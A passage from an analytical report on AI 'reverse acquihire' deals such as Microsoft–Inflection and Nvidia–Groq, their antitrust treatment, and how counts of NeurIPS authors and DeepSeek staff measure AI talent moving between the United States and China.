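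The CMA kept the prices confidential, but *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) puts them at $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the waiver. Investors are also paid from the licence fee. Shareholders in an ordinary takeover are paid in proportion to their shares, but in a reverse acquihire the buyer rewards the people it wants through their new jobs, and everyone else depends on what the start-up passes on.

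Inflection's early investors reportedly received 1.5 times the $225 million they had invested, and later investors received 1.1 times their $1.3 billion. Those payouts would total about $1.77 billion, nearly three times the reported price of the deal. Either Inflection had a lot of cash left to return to investors or some of these figures are wrong.

These deals also attract companies because they can be faster than acquisitions. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced its deal with the chip designer Groq on 24 December 2025, and people began moving without waiting for regulators. When Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face outright in September 2026, it did not expect to complete the purchase until the first half of 2027.

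### What the licence adds to the people

An engineer who joins a rival can use her general skills there, but her old employer may sue if she uses its code or secret methods. Someone who wrote the code will find it hard to separate the two. Microsoft told the CMA that it took the licence so that its new staff could use their know-how without risking litigation.

A team hired along with a licence to its technology can therefore bring much of what a single hire has to leave behind, including its internal tools. The Inflection team could keep using its own technology, and the CMA found that Microsoft had also obtained access to Inflection's computing clusters.

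Hutchinson thinks the licence is mainly meant to protect the board and the founders. If the founders just left for better jobs, investors could accuse them of neglecting their duties. A large fee gives the investors some return and lets the board present the deal as a genuine sale of rights. Hutchinson cites a Wall Street Journal report on Google's deal with Character.AI, another chatbot start-up. In the report, people working on AI at Google said they didn't know what the company would do with the technology it had licensed.

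The licence can serve both purposes. Microsoft had a reason to stress the legal purpose, since it was trying to persuade the CMA that it had hired people rather than acquired a business. But if Hutchinson is right, the fee is a poor guide to the code's value.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained a team with "established projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working", and that it couldn't have got these by hiring the same number of people separately. The quoted phrase is close to a definition of team-embedded knowledge. The evidence came largely from company documents written around the time of the deal, so it is a better guide to what Microsoft expected from the team than to what the team later did.

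The transition agreement suggests that owning the code was not enough to run the business smoothly. Inflection still owned all its technology, yet its new staff needed help from the people who had left. Some of this help was probably the routine handover any departing employee might give.

### What the buyers and sellers did next

The table covers the best-known deals. Most of its prices and staff numbers are press figures collected by Haekens (2026) in *Reverse Acquihires in AI*. Meta's deal with Scale AI, which prepares training data, is a variant because Meta bought a large stake in the company. Groq designs chips, so its deal is evidence about this way of moving a team but not about model training.

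| Deal | Price | People moved | Rights obtained | What the buyer later shipped | What became of the seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Almost all staff | Non-exclusive licence | Copilot updates; MAI-1-preview, a language model, in August 2025 | Turned to business customers |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | At least $330 million, including a $25 million licence fee | Co-founders and two-thirds of staff | Licence to its models | Nova Act, an agent that operates a web browser, in March 2025 | Four staff left by August 2025 |
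| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and 30 of 130 staff | Non-exclusive licence | Gemini models, which founder Noam Shazeer helped to lead | Stopped training its own models; staff own the company |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14 billion | Chief executive and a few researchers | 49% stake | Muse models | Still operating; cut 200 jobs a month later |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Founders and core technical staff | Non-exclusive licence | Antigravity, a coding tool, in November 2025 | Cognition, another AI start-up, bought it the same month |
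| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion | About 90% of staff | Non-exclusive licence | Groq 3 LPX, in production by August 2026 | Dropped chip design; runs an AI cloud service |

Several teams were productive soon after they moved. Google released Antigravity four months after hiring Windsurf's founders, and Amazon released Nova Act nine months after the Adept deal. Both teams had already been building similar products. This fits the evidence from surgeons that experience with the exact task helps most. A team that moves under a licensing deal should also have fewer new systems to learn than a surgeon at a new hospital.

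The Inflection team looks slower. According to the CMA, Pi's general abilities were broadly comparable with those of many competitors when the team left, but Microsoft AI didn't release a large language model of its own until 17 months later. Microsoft could already use OpenAI's models and had put the newcomers to work on Copilot, its existing assistant, so the delay need not mean that the team had lost its skill.

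Groq's team finished a chip that it had already planned. Tom's Hardware's *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* reports that the chip inside the LPX is apparently the one on Groq's roadmap in August 2023. By August 2026, Nvidia had it in full production. The team clearly still worked well enough to finish a chip, but completing an existing design is an easier test than starting a new one. The later versions on Nvidia's roadmap should be a better test.

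The share of colleague pairs that moved together, estimated with the formula for surviving pairs, varies widely across these deals. It is about 81% for Groq if 90% of the staff moved, about 44% for Adept, and only 5% for Character.AI, where 30 people left. Yet the Character.AI deal brought Google one of the leaders of Gemini. This favours the view that a few individuals hold most of the know-how, although the 30 may have included everyone who mattered for training. Shazeer and his co-founder had also worked at Google before, so they were returning to familiar colleagues and systems.

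Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after the deal. A licence remains valid when people leave, but Google no longer has the person who was probably its main reason for paying $2.7 billion.

This evidence measures productivity less precisely than the rankings of stock analysts did. The buyers added their own chips, money and staff, which could easily hide a fall in the team's contribution.

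The sellers may be the better test of whether written material is enough to continue the work. The licences they granted were non-exclusive, so they kept their code, data and documents and lost mainly people. Character.AI then stopped training models, Groq stopped designing chips and Adept shrank to four people. If written material were enough, they could have hired replacements and carried on.

But money could explain much of this. Haekens attributes Character.AI's decision to a lack of capital, and Inflection had been struggling to win users before its team left. Once a start-up has passed the licence fee on to its investors, it may not be able to afford another training run, even with excellent staff. Windsurf, which still had a product and about 250 employees, found a buyer within days.

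Groq did keep its know-how in operating the chips. It claims to be the only team with experience of running its type of chip in production at scale, and it now plans to use the version that Nvidia sells. The claim is marketing, but it makes sense that operating experience stayed with the data centres when the designers left with their design skills.

### Why the deals have not needed a merger filing

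The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division before completing most large acquisitions. The agencies review most deals worth more than $133.9 million, according to Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With “acqui-hiring” In The Tech Sector*, and the companies must wait during the review.

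The law covers acquisitions of shares or assets. According to a 2026 legal analysis on Mondaq, the FTC office in charge of the rules has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset under the law, whatever it costs. Hiring a company's staff, even its most important people, doesn't require a filing either. A buyer can therefore spend $20 billion on a non-exclusive licence and a team without having to file.

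Rule 801.90 is meant to stop companies from exploiting such gaps. It requires the agencies to disregard any arrangement companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" the Act and to apply the law to "the substance of the transaction". In July 2026, the FTC announced a $12 million settlement under this rule with the medical device maker Edwards Lifesciences and the seller Genesis Medtech. According to Mondaq's *Substance Over Form*, Edwards had bought a company for $115 million up front, just below the $119.5 million threshold at the time, and deferred further payments. Edwards didn't admit wrongdoing.

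In earlier cases, investors had arranged for banks or partnerships to buy shares for them in ways that required no filing under a literal reading of the rules. Once the agencies disregarded these arrangements, they could identify an ordinary purchase that the companies should have reported.

It is less clear what underlying transaction the agencies would find in a reverse acquihire. The licence and the jobs are real, and neither requires a filing on its own. The analysis on Mondaq argues that Rule 801.90 shouldn't apply unless the agencies can show subterfuge and a lack of economic substance. That seems a fair reading of the past cases, but it depends on the FTC's view that a non-exclusive licence isn't an asset, which the FTC could change. In March 2026 the FTC asked for public comments on several gaps in the rules, including reverse acquihires. Mondaq's *The HSR Rollercoaster* reports that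 the FTC expected to propose new rules by the end of the year.

A deal that does not have to be reported can still be illegal. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions of assets that may substantially reduce competition, and the antitrust agencies can challenge an acquisition after it is complete. National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust* summarises David Wong's argument in the Yale Law Journal that human capital may be an asset under this section. On that view, hiring a start-up's leaders and core technical team could count as an acquisition.

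It is difficult to treat a group of hires as an acquisition because a company doesn't own its staff, and they can resign the next day. If every group of hires counted, competition law could apply to ordinary recruitment. To distinguish the two under British law, the CMA asks whether the people and other assets allow part of the old business to continue under the buyer. It decided that the Inflection team and its know-how would have met this test even without the licence.

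### The Groq inquiry and the shareholders' suit

The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to avoid review. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, relays a New York Times report that the inquiry began soon after the deal was announced and that the department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The department could seek fines but is unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal. An Nvidia spokesperson called the deal an example of the American system working as designed. Stanciuc points out that this defends the result but doesn't address whether Nvidia chose the structure to avoid scrutiny.

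Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told staff that "we are not acquiring Groq as a company". But Nvidia recorded $14.4 billion of goodwill from the deal and only $2.5 billion for the technology, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Under US accounting rules, a company records goodwill only when it acquires a business. Accounting and competition law define a business differently, so the goodwill entry doesn't prove that Nvidia should have filed, but it makes the deal harder to describe as a simple licence.

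Nvidia attributed the goodwill mainly to the workforce and the future development of the technology. Tom's Hardware concludes that Nvidia valued the team and its future work far more than the existing design. The suit described below says Nvidia hired as many as 200 engineers, and with 200 the goodwill comes to $72 million per engineer. That figure doesn't measure what each engineer knew, because goodwill is whatever remains of the price after accountants have valued everything they can identify. It may include the extra profit Nvidia expected from combining the chip with its own products, or the benefit of having one fewer rival.

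In early October 2026, two former Groq engineers, Benjamin Serebrin and Joshua Rubin, sued Groq's former board and its founder, Jonathan Ross, in Delaware. They allege that directors with conflicts of interest failed to get the best terms for all shareholders and denied some of them a vote. Of the $20 billion, $17 billion was a licence fee for Groq's investors and $3 billion was Nvidia stock for engineers who moved to Nvidia. The plaintiffs say this arrangement let Ross and other senior staff take less for their shares and receive separate payment for joining Nvidia.

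Groq calls the suit meritless and says the deal was exceptionally good for its investors and employees. Axios reported in December 2025 that most shareholders would receive payouts tied to the $20 billion valuation, nearly three times Groq's valuation that September. The plaintiffs concede that no Delaware court has directly answered the question they raise. If they win, boards may have to give other shareholders more of the price, which would make these deals less attractive to founders. The case won't decide whether such a deal is a merger.

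The Justice Department is also conducting a broader investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden, before the Groq deal. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* describes questions about Nvidia's acquisitions, investments and sales practices. Officials have also considered whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who bought Groq chips and networking equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*. If it did, the competition problem would involve both how Nvidia obtained the team and how it sells the chips.

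### Mergers in disguise, or people moving to better jobs

Critics say these deals are mergers in all but name and that they damage competition. The CMA treated the Inflection deal as a merger but rejected the second claim and cleared it, because Pi had few users and Inflection put little competitive pressure on Microsoft, OpenAI or anyone else.

Groq is a stronger case for the critics. Nvidia dominates its market, and Groq, which was designing an alternative to Nvidia's chips, has now given up chip design and become an Nvidia customer. In a letter to Nvidia, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal argued that the non-exclusive licence is worth much less to other companies without the engineers who would have kept improving the technology. They have a point, because a rival could license the 2025 design but would struggle to find another team that knew how to produce the next one.

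Haekens also worries that these deals could reduce the supply of new start-ups. Investors back founders partly because of who they are, and may invest less if the founders can leave for a technology giant before the company is worth much. Staff who stay behind can be left without leaders or a clear future. These worries are reasonable, but judging by the prices in the table, investors don't always do badly. Adept's investors reportedly got their money back, and Character.AI's got about 2.5 times theirs.

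FTC commissioner Mark Meador has raised a different possibility, that companies hire talented people mainly to keep them from rivals. The deals in the table offer little support for this. Groq's engineers finished their chip, Shazeer worked on Gemini, and Amazon and Google soon released products in their new teams' fields. A buyer could still benefit from having one less rival, even if it made good use of the people it hired.

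However, these deals can move skilled people to companies that can use them better. A researcher who knows how to train a large model can't do much with that skill at a company that can't afford the chips. Character.AI's founders went from a start-up with about $200 million of funding to one of the richest companies in the world. People who negotiate their own jobs may also get better terms than those who arrive through a takeover. Hutchinson adds that a reverse acquihire is more efficient than buying an entire company because more of the money goes to the people the buyer wants.

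Compulsory review could itself break up a team. Hutchinson cites research that significant merger investigations now take nearly a year on average, and team members may accept other offers while they wait. If regulators blocked the deal, the start-up could still gradually lose its best people, but its investors would receive no licence fee and the team's working relationships would be lost.

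## How AI talent is counted, and how much of it trained in China

Hiring campaigns and team deals have mostly moved researchers between American companies. Governments worry more about moves between countries, above all from the United States to China. How much know-how could reach China this way depends partly on how many Chinese researchers work in America and how many of them return. The most widely quoted figures on both come from a count of people who publish at a single conference.

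### A count of conference authors

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is probably the most prestigious academic meeting in AI. The American think tank MacroPolo used NeurIPS authors as a sample of the world's best AI researchers in 2019 and 2022. According to *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, MacroPolo's staff picked accepted papers at random and looked up every author on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources. They counted the country where an author earned a first degree as the country of origin, and the author's current employer or university as the workplace. The 2019 sample included 675 authors and the 2022 sample 867.

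Origin in this sense isn't nationality. Someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in California may count as American, a problem MacroPolo acknowledged in an earlier study, *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019). A first degree also doesn't show where someone learned to train large models. A researcher with a first degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing, a doctorate from Stanford and five years at OpenAI counts as Chinese-origin, but a rival would mainly want what she learned in California.

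MacroPolo closed in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* continued the series in September 2026, using the 2025 conference, which had 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Its researchers used the 10,280 authors (40%) whose education and careers they could trace, rather than a random sample. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) explains that the career histories came from OpenReview, where authors submit papers and fill in their own profiles. AI tools processed the data and people checked the results.

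The Economist made a separate count for the same conference. It followed MacroPolo's method, with a random sample of 600 papers by almost 4,000 authors. The table compares these results with those of the earlier editions, most of which Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) report in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

| Count and conference year | Authors traced | First degree from China | Working in China | Working in the US | Chinese-origin researchers working in China |
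|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo, 2019 | 675 | 29% | 11% | 59% | 37% |
| MacroPolo, 2022 | 867 | Almost half | 28% | 42% | 58% |
| Carnegie Endowment, 2022 | 3,153 | 46% | 27% | 46% | 57% |
| The Economist, 2025 | Almost 4,000 | 51% | 37% | 32% | 68% |
| Carnegie Endowment, 2025 | 10,280 | 57% | 41% | 34% | 69% |

The year 2022 has two rows because the Carnegie Endowment recalculated it from a larger group of authors, as Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* explains. Carnegie's two rows are the best pair to compare.

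### What changed between 2022 and 2025

According to the Carnegie Endowment's figures, China overtook the United States in three years as the country where most of these authors work. The South Korean newspaper 세계일보 reports that 21.2% of 5,903 Chinese-origin researchers, or about 1,250 people, worked in the United States. They made up nearly 36% of the 3,514 researchers working there, slightly more than the share with a first degree from an American university. About 97% of the researchers working in China had a Chinese first degree.

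It is less clear whether America's reliance on Chinese-origin researchers is still growing. The Carnegie Endowment reports that their share of the American group rose by 4 percentage points after 2022, which implies a rise from about 32% to about 36%. But KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives the 2022 share as 38%, citing the Paulson Institute, which ran MacroPolo. If that figure is right, the share has since fallen slightly. MacroPolo's margin of error was 7 points for the whole sample and larger for subgroups like this one, so the two figures for 2022 may differ by chance. The share was 27% in 2019 and has probably been around a third or a little more since 2022.

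America's share of all authors fell by 12 points, and Chinese-origin researchers account for only 2.5 of those points. Researchers with American first degrees account for about 6. Roughly nine in ten of them still worked in the United States, but they fell from 20% of all authors to 13%. People from everywhere else account for nearly 4 points.

The number of Chinese-origin authors working in the United States also grew, from about 1,400 in 2022 to about 3,100 in 2025 if the traced authors are typical of the rest. Over the same period, the number working in China roughly quadrupled, and the conference as a whole grew from 9,617 authors to 25,677.

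China's share rose because more of the authors had studied there and because more of those who had studied there were working there. Either change alone would have raised the share by about 6 points.

### Who left and who never came

The share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in the United States fell from 32% to 21% between 2022 and 2025. Either they have been leaving, or fewer are going there. The difference matters for the spread of know-how, because only people who have worked in the United States can bring home experience gained there.

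Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in the 2019 sample, which Matt Sheehan had helped to collect. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese institutions and three had gone to other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. The ten who went to China included two start-up founders, two leaders at large AI companies and five professors, so even a small number of departures may matter.

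With only 100 people, the true share that moved to China could plausibly be between 5% and 18%. Even 18% would be too low to explain the change since 2022. If 32% of the 5,903 Chinese-origin researchers had still worked in the United States in 2025, there would have been about 1,880 of them instead of 1,250. Departures alone would account for the difference of 630 only if a third of those 1,880 had left within three years. In Sheehan and Zhuang's cohort, 13% left US institutions in six years, so most of the 630 probably never moved to the United States.

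The Economist found that the share of Chinese-origin authors with foreign graduate degrees who were working in China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. This seems to contradict Sheehan and Zhuang's finding, but The Economist compared the people who published in each year, whereas Sheehan and Zhuang followed the same people over time. The Economist's group also includes researchers who went home straight after a doctorate and those whose degrees came from countries other than the United States. It leaves out anyone who joined a secretive American lab and stopped publishing, which makes the share who returned look larger.

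The return rate probably did rise, but that explains less than half of China's gain. About three-fifths of the Chinese-origin authors in 2025 had continued their studies in China, so at most two-fifths had gone abroad for a graduate degree. If 28% of those returned, returnees made up about 11% of all Chinese-origin authors. At the old rate of 12%, they would have made up about 5%. The higher rate adds about 6 points, while the share working in China rose by about 35 points, from a third to 68%. Even if two-thirds had gone abroad, as MacroPolo found in a small sample from the 2018 conference, the higher rate would add only 11 points. Most of the remaining rise comes from people who did not study abroad.

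Another apparent contradiction is the Carnegie Endowment's finding that the flow of talent between the two countries is still 30 to 1 in America's favour, down from 46 to 1. That ratio compares Chinese-origin researchers in the United States with US-origin researchers in China. With about 1,250 in the first group, the second must contain only about 42, up from about ten in 2022. Some of the 42 may well be Chinese nationals who went to college in America and then returned. The ratio is a poor measure of how many people are returning, because it leaves out anyone who took a first degree in China and a doctorate in America before going home.

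The Carnegie Endowment's statement that the United States "saw a net gain of +2,145 researchers in 2025" is also easy to misread, because the number comes from comparing where people took their first degrees with where they work now. A professor who left Beijing for an American doctorate in 1995 still counts towards the gain for 2025. On the same basis, China has a net loss of 1,729, even though its share of the world's authors is rising quickly.

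Evidence from other fields gives some reason to expect more departures. More than nine in ten Chinese nationals who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, but Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* notes that the rate has since fallen. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) describes thousands of Chinese researchers leaving across all fields. Sheehan and Zhuang last checked their cohort in 2025, so their data would not show any surge in 2026. The cohort also consists of people who were already publishing at the top conference in 2019, and younger researchers may be more willing to leave.

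The Carnegie Endowment attributes the shift to better jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

### Net migration in the Stanford AI Index

*Research and Development* (2026), part of the annual AI Index from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. But the accompanying chart plots net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. If arrivals fall from 1,000 to 950 while departures stay at 900, net flow halves although arrivals have dropped by only 5%.

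Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the 12-month rolling average of America's net flow of AI authors and inventors as 324.6 in 2022 and 26.0 in 2025. If these are monthly figures, as they appear to be, the net gain fell from about 3,900 people a year to about 310. America still gained slightly more people than it lost, in a population of 220,520 AI authors and inventors.

This is good evidence that the United States has lost much of its advantage in attracting talent, but it doesn't show whether the cause is fewer arrivals or more departures. It is also a poor guide to moves between the United States and China, because the underlying data, from Zeki Data, cover only talent outside China.

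### What a count of papers misses

Publishing at NeurIPS has become a less reliable sign that someone can train a frontier model. Stanford HAI found that companies contributed to 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2022, but only six of the top 100 from 2024. A researcher who leaves a university for OpenAI and stops publishing is no longer counted in the American total, even if they still work in California.

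Institutional rankings may already reflect this. In 2022, Google was the top workplace for NeurIPS authors, and Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten. By 2025, according to 세계일보, Peking University ranked first and Tsinghua second, Google had fallen to seventh, and Microsoft and Meta had dropped out of the top ten. The growth of Chinese universities explains some of this change. But Meta fell despite its 2025 hiring campaign, so its lower rank for papers does not show that it lacked researchers.

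Counting conference authors could miss a very large number of people. Zeki's study of staff at ten companies covers 20,900 people, nearly as many as there were authors at the entire 2025 conference. Some of them publish, but many of those who know most about large training runs probably don't.

Researchers in China may also have stronger reasons to publish. The Economist says that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that China's open-source culture may encourage company researchers to publish too. If so, the count would exaggerate China's share of the world's talent even if the data had no errors.

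The 2025 sample depends on authors who keep detailed profiles, and it over-represents universities. The Carnegie Endowment's researchers argue that this affects the direction of their results for Europe but not for the United States or China, Hindustan Times reports. They may be right about the direction, but the size of China's lead is less certain, since it is 660 people among the 10,280 traced. If the United States led by just over 4 percentage points among the 15,397 untraced authors, the two countries would be level. China also led in The Economist's random sample, by 37% to 32%, so its lead among authors is probably real.

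Many of these authors are also students. MacroPolo counted a doctoral student's university as their workplace, and the Carnegie Endowment says it kept the same method. A student in Beijing who helped with one paper therefore counts as much as the person who runs pretraining at Google. Students make up 47% of active AI researchers in China, compared with about 30% in the West, according to figures from the data company Digital Science quoted in The Economist. Many of the students in China have yet to choose a first employer, so it is too early to say that China has kept them.

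Other definitions of an AI researcher produce very different totals. Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026). Zeki's total for the United States is almost 16 times as high as Digital Science's. Both counts could be right, since Zeki includes people who have contributed data sets, models and inventions.

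The Economist calculated that top researchers based in China could outnumber those based in America two to one in 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. This is quite plausible for conference authors, because the ratio of Chinese to American authors in the Carnegie Endowment's data doubled between 2022 and 2025. But it would be much harder to tell from such a result which country had more people who could manage a frontier training run.

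### Who works on the models themselves

Counts of the people who built a particular model would be better evidence, but few exist. The Economist looked up 483 people whom OpenAI credited as contributors to GPT-5 and found that 15%, or about 72, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That share is less than half the Chinese-origin share among American NeurIPS authors. But OpenAI's list includes marketing, design and leadership staff. If only half the people on the list did research, and all 72 were among them, the share among researchers would be about 30%.

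The figure is higher at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where half of the first researchers were from China, according to a leaked list. The list covers a small, hand-picked group and predates many arrivals and departures. "From China" could also refer to where the researchers were born rather than where they earned their first degree.

These two lists give a wide range for the share of Chinese-origin staff at American frontier labs. Even at the low end, dozens of people at a single lab would have both experience of frontier models and ties to China. The labs also depend on these people's work, and a rule that drove them out could cause the transfer of know-how it was meant to prevent.

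A better count would separate people who work on pretraining, post-training and cluster operations, and track each group for several years. Labs have little reason to publish such a count, because recruiters could use it to find people to hire.

Chinese labs depend less on foreign experience, judging by DeepSeek, the one outsiders have studied most closely. The Hoover Institution traced the 356 researchers credited on its seven main papers and found that more than half had never held an affiliation outside China.

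## Researchers who return to China, and those who never left

Researchers who return to China from the United States bring different knowledge depending on when they left. Someone who returns straight after a doctorate has learned how to do research but may never have seen a frontier lab train a model. Only people who have worked at a frontier lab, for example on Google's Gemini or OpenAI's agents, can tell a Chinese lab about its current practice, including what it has tried recently and what failed.

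### Four returnees and their employers

Yang Zhilin was back in China by 2023, when he founded Moonshot AI. According to The Business Times' *归国者*, a 2026 feature on returnees, he had studied at Tsinghua, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and done AI research at Google Brain and Meta. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) mentions Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has at least 2 trillion parameters, in describing how Chinese start-ups gained on the American leaders in the summer of 2026.

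Yang can't have brought home OpenAI's methods for training reasoning models, because OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model, o1, until 2024. His success is better evidence for the value of American research training, or of a founder who can raise money and attract staff.

Wu Yonghui, Yao Shunyu and Zhou Hao all joined Chinese companies after working at frontier labs. Wu was a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, where he helped develop Gemini. He joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in 2025 and heads research in its AI arm. Yao led several agent projects at OpenAI before Tencent made him its chief AI scientist. He shares his name with another AI researcher, and The Business Times calls him Vinces Yao. Zhou led reinforcement learning for Gemini before joining Alibaba in January 2026.

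Their influence is hard to detect in what these companies have done since. Tencent says that activity around its Hunyuan models has increased markedly since Yao arrived, but more activity doesn't necessarily mean better models, and Tencent has an incentive to praise a prominent hire. Alibaba now has Qwen3.8-Max, a model about as large as Kimi K3, and in September 2026 it announced plans for models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters. But its Qwen models were already good before Zhou came. DeepSeek's R1 paper, published a year before his move, describes smaller models that DeepSeek built on Qwen. Wu's job covers so much of ByteDance's research that no single model would be a fair test of what he brought.

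Wu and Yao at least have the kind of authority that Samsung gave its Korean-American engineers. To find out how much difference such people make, one could compare their employers with a good Chinese lab that had hired nobody like them, and DeepSeek is fairly close to being such a lab.

### The people behind DeepSeek

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) reconstructs the career of each researcher named on DeepSeek's first five papers, using the universities and employers recorded in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published Zegart and Johnston's update, which adds the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models.

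| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Never outside Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| With any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
| Average citations, authors with a US affiliation | About 2,200 | 4,108 |
| Authors on every paper | 31 | 31 |
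| Of these, never outside Chinese institutions | 14 | 10 |

The figures are evidence against the idea that a Chinese lab needs people from American frontier labs. Even among the minority who went to America, most didn't stay long. In the 2025 data, 31 of the 49 had an American affiliation for one year and nine for two to four years.

Few of them had been at an institution that trained frontier models, either. The study lists 65 American institutions, mostly universities. The list includes Google but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. The Google affiliation was current in 2025, which suggests someone who had moved to Google rather than returned from it.

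There is also evidence that the returnees were important. The 80 authors with an American affiliation are the most cited in the pool, and only ten of the 31 people who worked on every paper have spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Four people were core contributors to both DeepSeek's 2024 coding model and R1. The 2025 study records a foreign affiliation for each of them, including Carnegie Mellon, the University of Michigan and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. A few people with foreign training could have set the standard for everyone else.

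The update describes the 80 researchers as carrying methods from the American research system, and in a policy brief Zegart and Johnston call such returns "a key mechanism for strategic knowledge transfer". But Zegart and Johnston observed only where people had been, not how much they learned there, which may have varied widely, or what they taught colleagues at DeepSeek.

We can't tell from citations who supplied the know-how. Every author of a DeepSeek paper is credited with all of its citations, so someone who labelled data gets as many as the engineer who kept the training run from failing. The update attributes part of the recent rise to how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's 2025 work. Knowing how to rescue a failing run earns an engineer no citations unless somebody publishes the method. In the 2025 study, the 31 regular authors had a median of 501 citations, compared with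 338 for the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1, yet OpenAI had produced its reasoning model first.

The catalogue also seems to mix up people who share a name. The American employers in the 2025 study include Pfizer, Amgen, FuelCell Energy and Boston Children's Hospital, all unlikely employers for language-model researchers. One of R1's core contributors is listed at Pharmaron, a drug research company. The study also lists Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, which doesn't fit the usual account of his career in Chinese finance.

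If OpenAlex has merged the records of different people, the error would exaggerate the importance of returnees. A merged record combines their affiliations and citations, so some researchers who never left China would appear to be highly cited authors with American experience.

The 2025 data and the update both count 31 regular authors, who worked on every DeepSeek paper covered. Anyone who worked on all seven papers in the update also worked on the first five, so these must be the same 31 people. Yet the number with no foreign affiliation fell from 14 to 10, which would mean that at least four of them gained one within about a year while still contributing to DeepSeek's papers. The drop is more likely to reflect changes in the catalogue than moves abroad.

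Other errors would hide foreign experience. A student who took a master's degree in California and published nothing there would look home-trained. Nvidia is missing from the list of American employers, although Pan Zizheng, who co-wrote the V3 report, was there when he chose DeepSeek in 2023. The update also has no affiliations for 85 of the 356 authors. The home-trained share would be 65% if all 85 had stayed in China and 41% if none had.

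I̶t would take very large errors, all in the same direction, to turn DeepSeek into a company of returnees from frontier labs.

Its record is good evidence that a team trained mostly in China can get close to the frontier without them. It could still have learned a lot from American labs' papers and models.

### Pay, posts and grants

Chinese companies try hard to hire from American labs. When Meta said in April 2026 that it would lay off 10% of its staff, a Beijing headhunter named Allen Sun quickly booked a trip to Menlo Park, California. Mint reported in May that some of his clients let him promise salaries that match or exceed Silicon Valley pay. American companies still generally pay much more than Chinese ones, according to the same article, so these offers probably go to few people.

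Ordinary offers are lower but still attractive. A postdoctoral researcher in Singapore had Chinese offers before he graduated. He described technical management jobs paying 2 million to 3 million yuan a year (about S$380,000 to S$569,000) and associate professorships with the right to build a research team. ByteDance and the video company Kuaishou had recruitment stands at the 2025 NeurIPS conference in San Diego.

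Local governments add their own incentives. Shenzhen advertises tax breaks and more than $700,000 in subsidies for qualified returnees, and Shanghai's Pudong district offers up to about $14.7 million in project funding for top young scientists and engineers. Another Shanghai district has a programme open to, among others, people with doctorates who have held senior positions at companies abroad. That criterion selects for industrial experience as well as a doctorate. The programme pays a living allowance of up to nearly $300,000 and gives start-ups free or cheap offices.

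Some returnees told Mint that being Chinese had made it harder for them to reach leadership roles in the United States. China can offer them a laboratory or a whole division to lead. Zhu Song-Chun went back in 2020 after 28 years in America and founded an AI institute in Beijing. He reportedly told a friend that China gave him resources he could never have had in the United States.

These incentives may be persuading younger people to return. In a LinkedIn survey of more than 1,000 Chinese doctoral students abroad, 59% planned to return in 2025, up from 38% a year earlier. But four out of five Chinese nationals who received American research doctorates in the year to June 2024 intended to stay in the United States. The two surveys cover different groups and dates, and neither is confined to AI.

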